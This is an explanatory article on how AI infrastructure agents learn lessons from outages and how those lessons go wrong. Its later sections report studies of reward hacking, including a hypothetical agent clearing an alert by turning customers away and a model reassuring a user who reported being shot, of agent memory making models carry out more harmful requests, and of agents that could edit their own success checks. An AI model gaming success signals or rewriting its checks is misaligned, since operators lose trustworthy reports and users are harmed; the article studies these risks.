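# Checking what AI infrastructure agents learn from incidents

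## How an infrastructure agent learns from incidents

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that observes running computer infrastructure, such as servers, networks and cloud services, and diagnoses faults in it or changes it. Many newer agents are large language models with access to logs, measurements and a command line. Until recently, such agents usually retained nothing from one outage to the next. Some now keep lessons. A lesson is anything an agent retains from past incidents that changes what it does later, whether a paragraph of text, a small program or a change to a model's weights.

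Faults recur, and an infrastructure agent that learns from incidents could get faster at repairing familiar ones, as human operators do. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Google that a good playbook (a stored procedure for recognising and repairing one kind of fault) cuts the average time to repair by roughly a factor of three. But a lesson can end an outage and still be wrong, because it names the wrong cause, applies too widely or describes a system that has since changed. Anyone who checks an agent's lessons therefore needs to know when during an incident the agent forms them and how it stores them.

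### From alert to review

An incident is a period in which a service fails to meet its stated objective or is at credible risk of doing so. Operators often state that objective as a number, called the service-level objective. For a payment service, it might be to answer 99 per cent of requests within half a second. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI for IT operations, divides incident handling into six stages: detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning.

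A team releases a new version of a payment service. The new version keeps objects in a cache with no size limit, so its memory use climbs. The program spends more and more time on garbage collection, which clears memory it no longer needs, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service retries calls that time out. These retries add traffic and cause more delay, until the service breaches its service-level objective and triggers an alert.

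Detection is the alert. Triage groups it with other alerts from the same fault, such as those from checkout, and routes them all to an owner. Localisation narrows the search to the payment service, which is difficult because retries and queues can make a healthy neighbouring component look worse than the faulty one. Diagnosis explains the mechanism. Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the cause. In the learning stage, which human teams often conduct as a written post-mortem, someone turns the verified outcome into a better procedure, a new monitor or a regression test.

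Zhao and colleagues use "root cause" to mean the earliest condition in the investigated causal chain on which an operator could have acted. Here the root cause is the release, the alert is a symptom, and the orders that customers abandon are the impact. The definition covers only the part of the chain that was investigated. If the investigation stops at "the service ran out of memory", that becomes the recorded root cause, and nothing in the record will show that the chain went further back.

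Two actions will clear the alert. The first is to restart the pod, the unit that holds a running copy of a program in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines. Restarting empties the memory and lowers latency, but the leak starts again from zero. The second is to roll back the release, which removes the faulty cache. Even then, recovery is complete only once the queues behind the service have drained and the objective holds again. Suppose an agent handled the incident and kept one sentence from it, either "restart the pod when latency rises" (Lesson A) or "roll back the release" (Lesson B). In the minutes after the repair, the latency graph looks much the same either way.

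In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) describe what an agent should do in a nearly identical case, where a latency objective is breached just after a routine deployment. It should fetch the recent changes, run a few queries that distinguish between the possible causes, propose a mitigation such as a rollback, and put any actual change through policy checks and a limited trial. An agent that skips those queries can still fix the outage, but it has little basis for choosing lesson B over lesson A when it records one.

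### Where a lesson can live

Lessons stored in a model's weights are the hardest to inspect. In reinforcement learning, a controller takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its weights so that it becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded actions in similar states. In a data centre's cooling plant, the state consists of temperatures and computing load, the actions are set points such as the temperature of the chilled water, and the reward falls as energy use or overheating rises. A controller that decides how many servers to run could learn the same way, with a reward based on latency and cost.

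Some of these controllers have run real equipment. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent, which Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 for a controller in a production data centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments by Luo and colleagues in two commercial buildings, where the learned controller only recommended set points to the existing control system and handed control back whenever it had no safe action. However, Google's widely cited 40 per cent reported cut in cooling energy drew criticism for its lack of peer review, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not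 kept pace with the algorithms.

Cooling controllers learn from ordinary operation as well as from trouble, so the word "incident" fits them only loosely. But researchers have also trained models on incident history itself. Zhao and colleagues list a fine-tuned model that Ahmed and colleagues evaluated on more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents, and ThinkFL, which learns to locate faults through reinforcement fine-tuning. If such a model acquired lesson A, it would become more likely to recommend a restart whenever latency is high. Because the lesson would be stored in the model's weights and not as a sentence in a file, a checker would find it mainly by watching what the model does.

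An agent's operational memory is everything it stores outside its weights. The simplest form is text. An agent can keep whole trajectories, the recorded sequences of its observations and actions, or it can condense them. The University of Washington group behind Li and colleagues' system built an early prototype that condensed them. *The Long Game*, the group's post on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional body for operating-systems researchers, explains that the agents wrote a post-mortem after each incident and merged the post-mortems into a running summary. In the summary, a note that one service crashed because of a wrong database port became a general warning that services often fail because of incorrect connection details. Anyone can read and correct such a note, but its effect on the agent is less certain because the agent has to find it at the right moment and give it the right importance.

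Code is stricter. A detector is a small program that checks system state and reports when a known condition holds. It runs without a language model and always returns the same result for the same state, so an engineer can test it like any other program. But it encodes only the condition, so the reason the condition matters and what to do about it have to be recorded elsewhere, usually in text beside the detector.

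Agents can also build such a store without any open-ended reasoning. *Incident Memory* (2026) describes a system that extracts playbooks from old incident records by finding steps that recur in the same order. From a public log of 23,110 real IT service cases, it extracted 39 playbooks, which covered 84.3 per cent of the incidents that the researchers had held back. Such coverage measures how regular people's habits are. If the payment company's staff had always restarted the pod, the system would produce lesson A.

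### One learning cycle, step by step

Li and colleagues at the University of Washington built the Self-Defining Operator (SDO), which runs applications on Kubernetes. SDO combines text and code, and its published design is detailed enough to follow from start to finish.

The cycle starts before any incident, when a human operator describes in ordinary language what a healthy application looks like. A subagent called the health judge turns this description into health checks, which are programs that use system state to test whether the service is working as its owner defined. These checks are SDO's first detectors. Another subagent writes a short architecture summary of the application's services and their dependencies.

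Once the application is live, a monitor runs the detectors at set intervals against a read-only snapshot of the system. These checks don't use a language model, so monitoring a healthy system requires no model calls. SDO ignores a failure that clears by the next evaluation. If the detector keeps firing, the monitor dispatches a responder, the subagent that handles incidents. The response is an unprompted action, which the agent starts based on its own observation, without a human request.

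The responder first reads an index with one line for each existing playbook. On a new application the index is empty, so it has to investigate. It forms a candidate cause, works out what else would be true of the system if that cause were correct, and checks for it. Li and colleagues give the example of a service that keeps crashing. The responder suspects the configuration. If so, the service should refer to a ConfigMap (a named set of configuration values in Kubernetes) that does not exist. The responder writes and runs a short script that lists the service's references and reports the missing ones, and finds that the ConfigMap is missing.

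The responder then repairs the fault. If the fault is in the application's own files, the responder corrects it there and redeploys, so that the next release does not bring it back. The responder continues until every detector reports a healthy state, because one incident may contain several independent faults.

The responder reflects only after that, in the same session and with the investigation still in its context. It writes a playbook and a detector. The playbook explains how to tell whether this root cause is present and how to repair it, and includes the scripts that proved useful. It uses placeholders such as "affected service" instead of real names so that it can be applied to other services. The detector for the missing ConfigMap is about a dozen lines of code. It checks every ConfigMap that each deployment (the Kubernetes object that manages a service's pods) refers to. If one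 is missing, it reports the deployment, the missing name and the playbook to open.

In the prompt for this step, the researchers require the responder to trace every step of a playbook to something it observed, and to leave out plausible steps that it never ran. They also ask for a causal chain from cause to symptoms to repair, and for a "decide step", a check that separates this cause from others that produce the same symptoms. For the payment leak, a decide step might compare the memory growth of the new version with that of the old one under the same traffic.

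SDO's software accepts the new files if the detector compiles against a fixed interface and every playbook it names exists. These checks don't test whether the playbook names the true cause. When the playbook is written, that depends on how well the responder investigated the incident and followed its prompt.

When a ConfigMap next goes missing, perhaps on another service, the detector fires and supplies the playbook with the names filled in. The responder confirms that the ConfigMap is absent before it changes anything, and goes back to open investigation if the ConfigMap is present. SDO also logs which detectors fired in each session and which playbooks the responder then applied. A detector is too broad if it fires but its playbook never helps. For example, the missing-ConfigMap detector would be too broad if it flagged references that the application's developers had marked as optional.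 If the responder reaches a playbook only by investigating from scratch, its detector is too narrow. The responder reads this log at later reflections and adjusts the detectors.

SDO does not delete a lesson for lack of use. Li and colleagues argue that a playbook which applies once a year is the kind an agent could not reconstruct by reasoning, and that pruning by frequency would remove it first. This is a fair argument, but the policy also keeps wrong lessons that seldom come up, and evidence that might expose them accumulates slowly in the log.

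Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's commercial agent for site reliability engineering (keeping services running) on its own cloud, keeps its lessons as text. dchelupati (2026) announced its general availability in March in a Microsoft blog post, *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release*. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Memory & Knowledge*, the agent reviews each conversation 30 minutes after it goes quiet and stores the symptoms, the root cause, the steps that worked and what did not work. It also maintains files of notes by topic and loads a short overview file into the model's instructions at the start of every conversation. According to Microsoft's *Review agent insights in Azure SRE Agent*, it also records a timeline, an evaluation of how the session went, and at most three findings about the system and two patterns of investigation per session. Users can rate these entries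 and trace each one back to the original conversation, but Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview* notes that the agent benefits from the entries whether or not anyone reviews them.

### When a lesson is right

Microsoft's documentation illustrates the agent's memory with an entry that resembles the payment leak. The entry lists server errors and memory at 95 per cent as the symptoms, a memory leak in a particular deployment as the root cause, and the fact that restarting did not help as the pitfall. It gives the step that worked as "Scaled up App Service SKU", which means moving to a larger tier of hosting. A larger machine gives a leak more room but does not stop it. The entry is only an example in a documentation table, so it is not evidence of how the product performs. It does illustrate how an entry can have the cause right and still pass on a doubtful action, which is why the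 question "is this lesson correct?" needs to be split up.

A lesson is correct if its stated cause is true, its scope is right, its action is right for that cause, and it still holds.

Lesson A, "restart the pod when latency rises", does badly on cause because it links a symptom to an action without naming a cause. Lesson B, "roll back the release", does better because it implies that the release caused the problem, which is true in the example. But a drop in latency right after the rollback would not be enough evidence for Lesson B. A rollback replaces the running pods with fresh ones, so it includes a restart, and latency would drop at first even if the release had not caused the problem. The agent would need to check again after enough time for a leak to have refilled the memory.

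Both lessons are too broad as worded. Latency rises for many reasons, and if a slow database is the cause, restarting the payment pod interrupts payments in progress without fixing the delay. Lesson B has no condition. A usable version would be something like "roll back when the service's memory has climbed steadily since the release and did not do so under the previous version." A lesson can also be too narrow. One that mentions the payment service by name doesn't help when the same caching library starts to leak memory in checkout. SDO's placeholders address this problem.

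The action needs its own test because knowing the true cause does not settle what to do. SIGOPS acknowledges that the SDO prototype occasionally resolved a failure by relaxing a resource limit when the real problem was a memory leak. An engineer who restarts the pod to gain an hour to prepare a rollback has acted sensibly, and a lesson that recorded the restart as a stopgap could pass. Lesson A fails this test because it presents the stopgap as the whole answer. A rollback can also be unsafe, because it reopens any security hole that the leaking release closed.

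Finally, a correct lesson can become wrong. When the developers put a limit on the cache, the condition behind lesson B disappears. If a later release changes the format of the stored payment data, rolling back past that release could do real damage. In a smaller example from SIGOPS, a post-mortem records that a service crashes without a certain environment variable. The note is useful until someone rewrites the service to work without the variable. After that, an agent that trusts the note wastes time investigating a cause that cannot occur, or puts the unnecessary setting back.

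### What agents may do, and what researchers have evaluated

The harm a wrong lesson does depends on what the agent can do with it. If a chatbot recommends a restart, an engineer can still reject the advice. Zhao and colleagues therefore sort systems by authority, which they define as the strongest behaviour a system performs without a new human decision. The lowest level, L0, covers programs that only score or classify the data they receive. The four levels above it cover agents and closely related systems. They placed 22 systems built on language models in these four levels, based on what each did in its evaluation rather than what its designers intended.

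| Level | What the system does | Systems in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| L1, copilot | Retrieves, explains and recommends; a human chooses and executes every action | 14 |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries and follows up the results, but changes nothing | 6 |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepares or executes a specific action after a human approves it | 0 |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and executes reversible actions approved in advance | 2 |

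The two systems with write authority are Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, executes the steps that its tools support and leaves the others to engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS repairs faults on its own and can undo its changes. It was evaluated on interactive benchmarks. Neither evaluation included a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. Bilal and colleagues, whose survey also covers network operations, also report that the evidence is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis and becomes weaker as systems get closer to being able to make changes.

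None of the 22 audited systems had an evaluation at the learning stage. Zhao and colleagues require that a verified outcome change what the system does later and that a later incident become easier to resolve. This standard is demanding, but I think a reasonable one would be no lower. Retrieving old incidents as background does not meet it. Several systems outside the audited group store procedures or shared notes between incidents, but Zhao and colleagues found no study in which a fault took less effort to resolve when it recurred.

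The survey's method limits how widely its finding applies. It excluded claims based only on marketing, and the 22 include no commercial agent like Azure's. Microsoft states that its agent needs a user's explicit approval for commands that write through the Azure command line, which would put it near L3. The survey's search also ended in August 2026. Li and colleagues have since measured learning directly. They report that stored lessons roughly halved the time SDO took to resolve recurring faults, though they tested it only on open-source test applications with deliberately injected faults.

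SDO does not fit neatly into one level of the authority scale. It repairs and redeploys without asking, which is L4 behaviour, but L4 also requires a predefined set of permitted actions, small-scale trials of each change and a kill switch. SDO's responder works through a command shell, whereas Zhao and colleagues argue that higher authority should come through a library of narrow, reversible actions rather than broader shell access.

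## How an agent comes to learn the wrong lesson

An infrastructure agent usually writes its lesson just after service recovers. It knows that its repair came before the recovery, but often doesn't know whether the repair caused the recovery or whether it found the true cause of the fault. Many wrong lessons start from that uncertainty, and some later affect largely unrelated incidents.

### Credit for the last action

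Suppose an agent correctly responds to the payment leak by rolling back the release. The queue of delayed payments takes ten minutes to drain, so latency stays high. The agent sees no improvement and restarts the checkout service. Two minutes later the queue is empty, latency falls and the alert clears. If the agent credits the last action before recovery, it will store "restart checkout when payments are slow", although the rollback fixed the problem.

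Agents also repair faults without correctly identifying what caused them. Li and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the same 200 incidents, in the same order, under four memory configurations. They created each incident by injecting one or more faults into four open-source applications. They scored whether the agent named the correct root causes, whether it removed the faults, and whether it did both.

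| Memory | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Past histories, retrieved by similarity | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Past histories, searched by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| SDO's playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

With SDO, the agent mitigated 80.9 per cent of incidents but both mitigated and diagnosed only 65.4 per cent. If the rates share a denominator, nearly one in five of the incidents it mitigated had a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. In some of these, the agent probably missed one of several faults. It then writes its playbook without knowing which diagnoses were wrong, because the tool that receives them returns only a neutral acknowledgement. In a real outage, the agent would also have no correct diagnosis to check against.

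The table does not support finer comparisons. The rates do not appear to be shares of 200 incidents, since those would end in .0 or .5 and none of these does. Li and colleagues do not state what they counted, so nobody can compute error bars from the published figures. SDO's lead of 2.7 points over an agent with no memory may be chance. The fall to 31.8 per cent is more than ten times as large, which makes it much harder to dismiss as chance.

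Misplaced credit can also build up over many incidents. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested several kinds of agent memory, including their own version of AutoRefine, a system that scores its lessons and deletes the weak ones. The score is, almost exactly:

score = (successes ÷ uses) × log(1 + uses)

A "use" is any task in which the lesson appeared in the agent's prompt, and a "success" is any such task that ended well. A success counts in the lesson's favor even if the agent didn't follow the lesson.

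Suppose lesson A, "restart the pod when latency rises", was in the prompt during 20 incidents, and 16 of them ended well for unrelated reasons. With natural logarithms, its score is 0.8 × log 21, or about 2.4. A rollback lesson that was in the prompt three times, and led to the right repair each time, scores 1 × log 4, or about 1.4. Every second round, the system deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of all lessons with at least three uses. The rollback lesson has just become eligible for deletion, and its lower score puts it at greater risk than lesson A.

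### Similar symptoms, different causes

Three months after the leak, payment latency rises again, this time because the database is slow. The incident has the same slow calls, timeouts and retries from checkout as the leak did. The payment service's memory use is flat, which rules out the leak, but the alert doesn't include memory use. An agent that looks for past incidents resembling the alert will find the leak first.

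The second configuration in the table searched its memory in roughly this way. It stored the full trajectory of every incident with a short summary, and converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieved the five nearest matches. Li and colleagues found that incidents with similar symptoms could rank above incidents with the same root cause, and that near-duplicates crowded the results as the memory grew. The agent often noticed that a retrieved summary did not fit and investigated from scratch, but sometimes the summary misled it.

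Better retrieval reduces this problem but does not remove it. In a separate test of retrieval alone, on incidents that repeated known faults, only 48 per cent of the playbooks that SDO's detectors suggested were relevant. One symptom often has several causes, and a detector cannot always tell them apart. The detectors also suggested playbooks for nine of 30 incidents where the library had no relevant playbook. The agent checked these suggestions against the live system and rejected them, and it was about as accurate as an agent without memory.

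A false match therefore does little harm when the lesson includes a fact to check, such as whether memory has climbed since the release. Lesson A includes no such fact, so if the agent restarts the pod and the database happens to recover by itself, it will count the incident as another success for lesson A.

The third configuration failed more strikingly. The agent read the summaries itself, decided which incidents were relevant and searched their trajectories. Every incident added another history, so the search took longer and longer. The agent delegated much of the search to subagents, which often duplicated one another's checks. It then reread the histories they had flagged.

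Li and colleagues found an anchoring effect in the trajectories: once an early history looked relevant, the agent tended to pursue that history's explanation even when later evidence pointed to a different cause. In the payment example, an agent that opened the record of the leak first might compare a week of memory-usage graphs and examine the cache without reading the database's slow-query log. The researchers did not measure how much of the decline came from anchoring and how much from the burden of searching. Diagnosis declined more than mitigation. On the same assumption about denominators, about half of this agent's successful repairs came with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. The history of each of those repairs then went into the memory the agent would search next time.

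### A rule without its conditions

Restarting a payment pod is fairly safe if other copies of the service can take over its traffic. An agent that has restarted one several times without trouble might store the rule "restart a pod that is running out of memory". If it then applies the rule to a service that holds unsaved orders in memory, the restart destroys them. The agent left out the condition about other copies because that condition was true in every incident it had seen, so nothing in its records showed that it mattered.

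Agent safety research has found a broader version of this problem. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents accumulate experience from harmless tasks only, such as navigating websites and doing simulated household chores, without changing the models' weights. When the agents were then given harmful requests, all seven models tested carried out more of them with this experience than without it, on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful requests for web-browsing agents, the share carried out rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

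A longer prompt can also make a model behave worse, so the researchers tested that explanation by replacing the retrieved experience with an equal amount of extra text in the agent's general instructions. With a memory that it updated as it worked, GPT-4o carried out 51 per cent of the harmful requests when given the experience and 38 per cent when given the extra instructions. Most of the change therefore came from the content of the experience. The agent became even less safe when it retrieved more of these harmless records at once.

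Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On BrowserART, most involved either generic steps for completing a task or steps that are harmless in one context but dangerous in another. The stored experience contained instructions for acting but almost none for holding back.

A coding agent showed a similar decline in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which uses "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning changes its behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. The agent spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and drawing strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code before it had these strategies, and 54.4 per cent with them in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per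 cent.

None of these agents ran infrastructure, and refusing a malicious request is different from leaving a healthy server alone. But an infrastructure agent's memory can easily have the same bias. SDO writes a playbook after it repairs something, so its library consists mainly of actions to take. An incident where the right decision was to wait for a queue to drain is less likely to produce a playbook.

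Adding examples of restraint can make an agent too cautious. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues included records of refusals in the agents' memory, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. An infrastructure agent with many memories of unnecessary restarts might similarly hesitate during a real outage.

### A lesson that games the success signal

The success signal is whatever the agent uses to decide that a repair worked. Suppose the payment company measures latency only for payments its service accepts. During the leak, the agent lowers the connection limit, and the service starts turning away a third of customers. The remaining payments go through quickly, the alert clears, and the agent stores "lower the connection limit when latency rises". This differs from misplaced credit because lowering the limit did clear the alert.

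Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. This can happen through memory alone, without training. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent received a set of past actions, the feedback on them and a new request. In one case, the agent's memory linked reassuring replies with good feedback. When a user reported having been shot, the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

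Leading models of the time chose the action that had received the best feedback in the past over the one that served the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of the cases. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5 did this least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Shao and colleagues designed these memories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the results show how readily a model takes one, not how often shortcuts arise in ordinary work.

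The researchers also report similar results from simulations of whole conversations, where the memory built up from the agent's own interactions. In one simulation, a customer-service agent worked through 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. With ten requests per test, one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, so a sudden jump between two tests would be weak evidence that the agent had passed some threshold.

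For an infrastructure agent, the comparable shortcut would probably look like a routine configuration change. Raising a timeout, shortening a queue or disabling a probe can make a failing measurement pass. Each can also be a legitimate repair, so the stored lesson may look reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know what the measurement leaves out.

### How errors spread through memory

A wrong record does more damage if the agent copies it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three agents that used past tasks as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified network attacks from traffic data. Most of the experiments used the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents began with 100 to 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

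The researchers compared four rules for adding to an agent's memory. The agent could store nothing new, every completed task, only what a language-model judge approved, or only results that matched the known answers closely enough. The last rule stood in for a careful human reviewer.

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The hospital agent's accuracy fell from 16.9 to 13.0 per cent, and the driving agent's success rate fell from 40.5 to 32.5 per cent. Filtering with the known answers raised these results to 38.9 and 50.9 per cent. With the automatic judge, the hospital agent reached 31.4 per cent, but the driving agent reached only 37.0 per cent, which was still below its result with nothing new stored. The network agent, whose task is closest to infrastructure work, gave three fewer correct answers out of 1,200 when it stored everything.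 Its best result was 63.3 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent with a fixed memory.

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call the experience-following property. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. Part of their evidence is a plot of the running averages of input and output similarity against each other. The plot is suggestive, but both averages can rise together simply because the memory is growing.

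In a more direct test, the researchers kept the same retrieved example for each driving task but replaced the agent's stored path with the correct one. Performance improved immediately under every rule. When the agent stored everything or relied on the automatic judge, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened as the run continued, as one would expect if copied errors returned to memory and became examples for later tasks. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the uncorrected version did slightly better.

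The researchers also started the driving agent with faulty examples by adding random noise to the paths in its initial memory. They then ran it on 500 tasks without storing anything new. Performance fell quickly, though they show the drop only as a curve, without figures. Since new errors could not accumulate in the fixed memory, copying the original bad examples was enough to cause the drop. An infrastructure agent could start in a similar position if a company loads it with years of incident records in which staff restarted everything.

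Deleting a record can help in this kind of memory because the record is itself the faulty example. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results, as measured against the known answers, the hospital agent's accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent and the network agent's from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent. When they used the automatic judge for both storage and deletion, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent because the judge's mistakes had removed useful examples.

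Many agents, however, store lessons separately from the records they came from. Wang and colleagues argue that in such systems an error can survive the deletion of its lesson, and they call the process error reproduction. In the payment example it would go as follows:

1. The agent stores lesson A.
2. During the next dozen latency incidents, it reads lesson A and restarts the pod, and latency falls for a while.
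3. An engineer notices that lesson A is wrong and deletes it.
4. The agent later reviews its past incidents for useful patterns. It finds a dozen restarts followed by recovery and writes lesson A again in slightly different words.

The engineer deleted the sentence stating lesson A but left the trajectories it had shaped. These records are accurate, since the agent did restart the pod and latency did fall. But they are misleading as evidence because the lesson had led the agent to restart the pod each time and try little else.

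Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this process in their experiments. They flagged a stored lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that did not. They then traced each newer lesson's ancestors, meaning the lessons that were in the agent's prompt when it produced the records behind the newer one. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points.

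This evidence is correlational. Difficult tasks may lead an agent both to retrieve certain lessons and to fail, which would make those lessons look harmful. Lessons on the same difficult subject would then be flagged in generation after generation, even if nothing passed from one lesson to the next. A lesson could also be flagged after only three retrievals, too few to measure a five-point difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the group sizes needed to judge uncertainty and that they have not rechecked the totals against the original logs.

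An experiment tested the first step in this process, whether faulty skills make an agent fail more often. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for the same purpose, one correct and one containing a wrong rule, and an agent attempted 30 tasks with each set. It succeeded on 40 per cent with the correct skills, 20 per cent with the faulty ones and 23 per cent with none. The agent therefore completed about one fewer task with faulty skills than with no skills. The experiment did not test whether the agent would derive new faulty skills from its failed attempts, the step that distinguishes error reproduction from ordinary copying.

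### Raw records or stored rules

Anti-Persistence, the remedy Wang and colleagues propose, stores trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves a few past trajectories and chooses how to use them. It can read them directly, extract a pattern of actions or build a plan from successes, or derive warnings from failures. It bases the choice on what worked for similar tasks, with a small penalty for extra model calls. It uses any guidance it writes only for the current task, then discards it. Bad guidance can still influence later tasks because the agent stores the resulting trajectory.

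The researchers compared this design with other kinds of memory on simulated household chores, online shopping and elementary science experiments. They used three open-weight models on each of these three kinds of task, which made nine settings. Each agent had ten rounds of practice on 50 tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

| What the agent keeps | Mean success across nine settings | Settings in which it beat raw trajectories |
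|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 0 |
| Stored rules | 49.0% | 2 |
| Trajectories and stored rules | 49.3% | 2 |
| Raw trajectories | 53.5% | – |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 9 |

Stored rules beat having no memory in all nine settings, in one case by 20 points. They also beat raw trajectories in two household settings, though by about one point or less. On the science tasks, combining rules with trajectories was the best memory design for one model, but it lowered another model's success rate from 9.4 per cent with no memory to 7.2 per cent.

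In a narrower comparison, the agents wrote temporary guidance as before, but some kept it for later tasks. Keeping it lowered success rates in all four settings tested. Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks fell from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent. The rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which started out much better at these tasks, fell only from 96.0 to 92.7 per cent.

Wang and colleagues found that raw trajectories were more useful than stored rules. This seems to contradict the 200-incident SDO experiment, in which raw histories made the agent worse and stored playbooks did not. Part of the conflict disappears when similar forms of retrieval are compared. The worst result in the SDO experiment came from an agent that could search a growing collection of histories without a fixed limit, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents normally received at most five trajectories, within a shared limit on prompt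 length. The closest equivalent in the SDO experiment, an agent that received five histories chosen by similarity, scored only 3.3 points below the agent with no memory.

The remaining difference is that five similar records helped in one study but not in the other. A plausible explanation is that a similar record is a much better guide to the right action in the household benchmark than in a computer cluster. The benchmark has only six types of task, and the instructions identify the type, so a record of heating a potato is a good guide to heating an egg. In a cluster, two incidents with almost identical alerts can need opposite repairs, and the SDO incidents often combined several faults.

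The two studies also tested different kinds of stored lesson. An SDO playbook should include a decide step, in which the agent checks the live system to rule out look-alike causes before it acts. Wang and colleagues' stored rules had no separate quality filter. When they added one, with GPT-5.5 reviewing each new skill before the agent could store it, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when they added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, its success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. A skill approved for storage did not always suit the next task. Wang and colleagues report no uncertainty estimates for either result.

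Neither study tested the other's design on its own tasks, and they used different models, so the reconciliation is an interpretation, not an experimental finding. For infrastructure, the SDO results deserve more weight because they come from faults in running applications. They support storing lessons that the agent checks against the live system each time, but give little support to keeping an unlimited archive of old incidents. They do not establish that playbooks make repairs more accurate, because the advantage over no memory was very small.

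Anti-Persistence would also change an engineer's job in checking the agent, because there would be no permanent lessons to correct before the next incident. The guidance that shaped a repair would exist only during that repair, unless the operator kept a copy for review where the agent could not retrieve it.

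## Setting a test of success that the agent cannot rewrite

An agent that decides when an incident is over also decides which of its actions become lessons. SDO's responder writes a playbook once every detector reports a healthy state. If the detectors report a healthy state too early, the responder stops and records what it has done so far as the repair. Later incidents won't expose the mistake if the agent judges them with the same detectors.

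The service's owner needs to set the test of success before the agent starts to learn. Anyone who writes a test after seeing a repair can easily write one that the repair passes, and so can an agent that can edit the test. The agent can still add detectors for particular faults, such as a missing configuration file, but it should not be able to change the checks that decide whether the service is healthy.

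### From a statement of health to checks

Suppose the payment company's owner says success means that customers can pay quickly and pay only once, and that a repair lasts and breaks nothing else. An engineer could turn each part of that statement into a program.

| Owner's words | Check | A false success it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can pay | At most one payment attempt in 1,000 fails for technical reasons, counting attempts the service turned away | Lowering the connection limit |
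| Quickly | The service answers 99 per cent of attempts within half a second | Declaring success while a backlog still slows payments |
| Only once | Every paid order has exactly one charge | Clearing a backlog by processing retried payments twice |
| The repair lasts | The checks above hold through eight hours of normal traffic, and memory use does not keep climbing | Restarting the pod |
| It breaks nothing else | Other services meet their own objectives, and no setting outside an agreed list has changed | Taking memory from checkout to give to payments |

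The first two checks should measure the service from outside, for instance with test payments that go through checkout as a customer's would. Li and colleagues similarly tell SDO's responder to send at least one representative request along each affected path, and to look for restart loops and failing dependencies even when users see no errors. But the responder chooses the paths and judges the results itself, so these instructions can't replace checks that someone else has set.

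How long a repair has to last to count as a success depends on the fault. If a leak takes six hours to slow the service again after a restart, a restart and a rollback will give similar readings after ten minutes. After eight hours, only the rollback still passes. When an operator compares two lessons, the choice of how long to wait before checking can also change the result.

Some tests can shorten the long wait to see whether a repair holds. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair live applications, restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, then checks that the repair still holds. The restart catches a repair that existed only in a running process. A restart would be the wrong test for the payment leak because it hides the leak.

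The checks need testing before anyone relies on them. For each of their 20 tasks, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a known correct repair passed and that doing nothing failed. The payment company could run the same tests by deliberately introducing a leak in a test copy of the service, and could also try the wrong repairs it already knows about. If restarting the pod passes, the engineer has to correct the checks before the agent learns from them.

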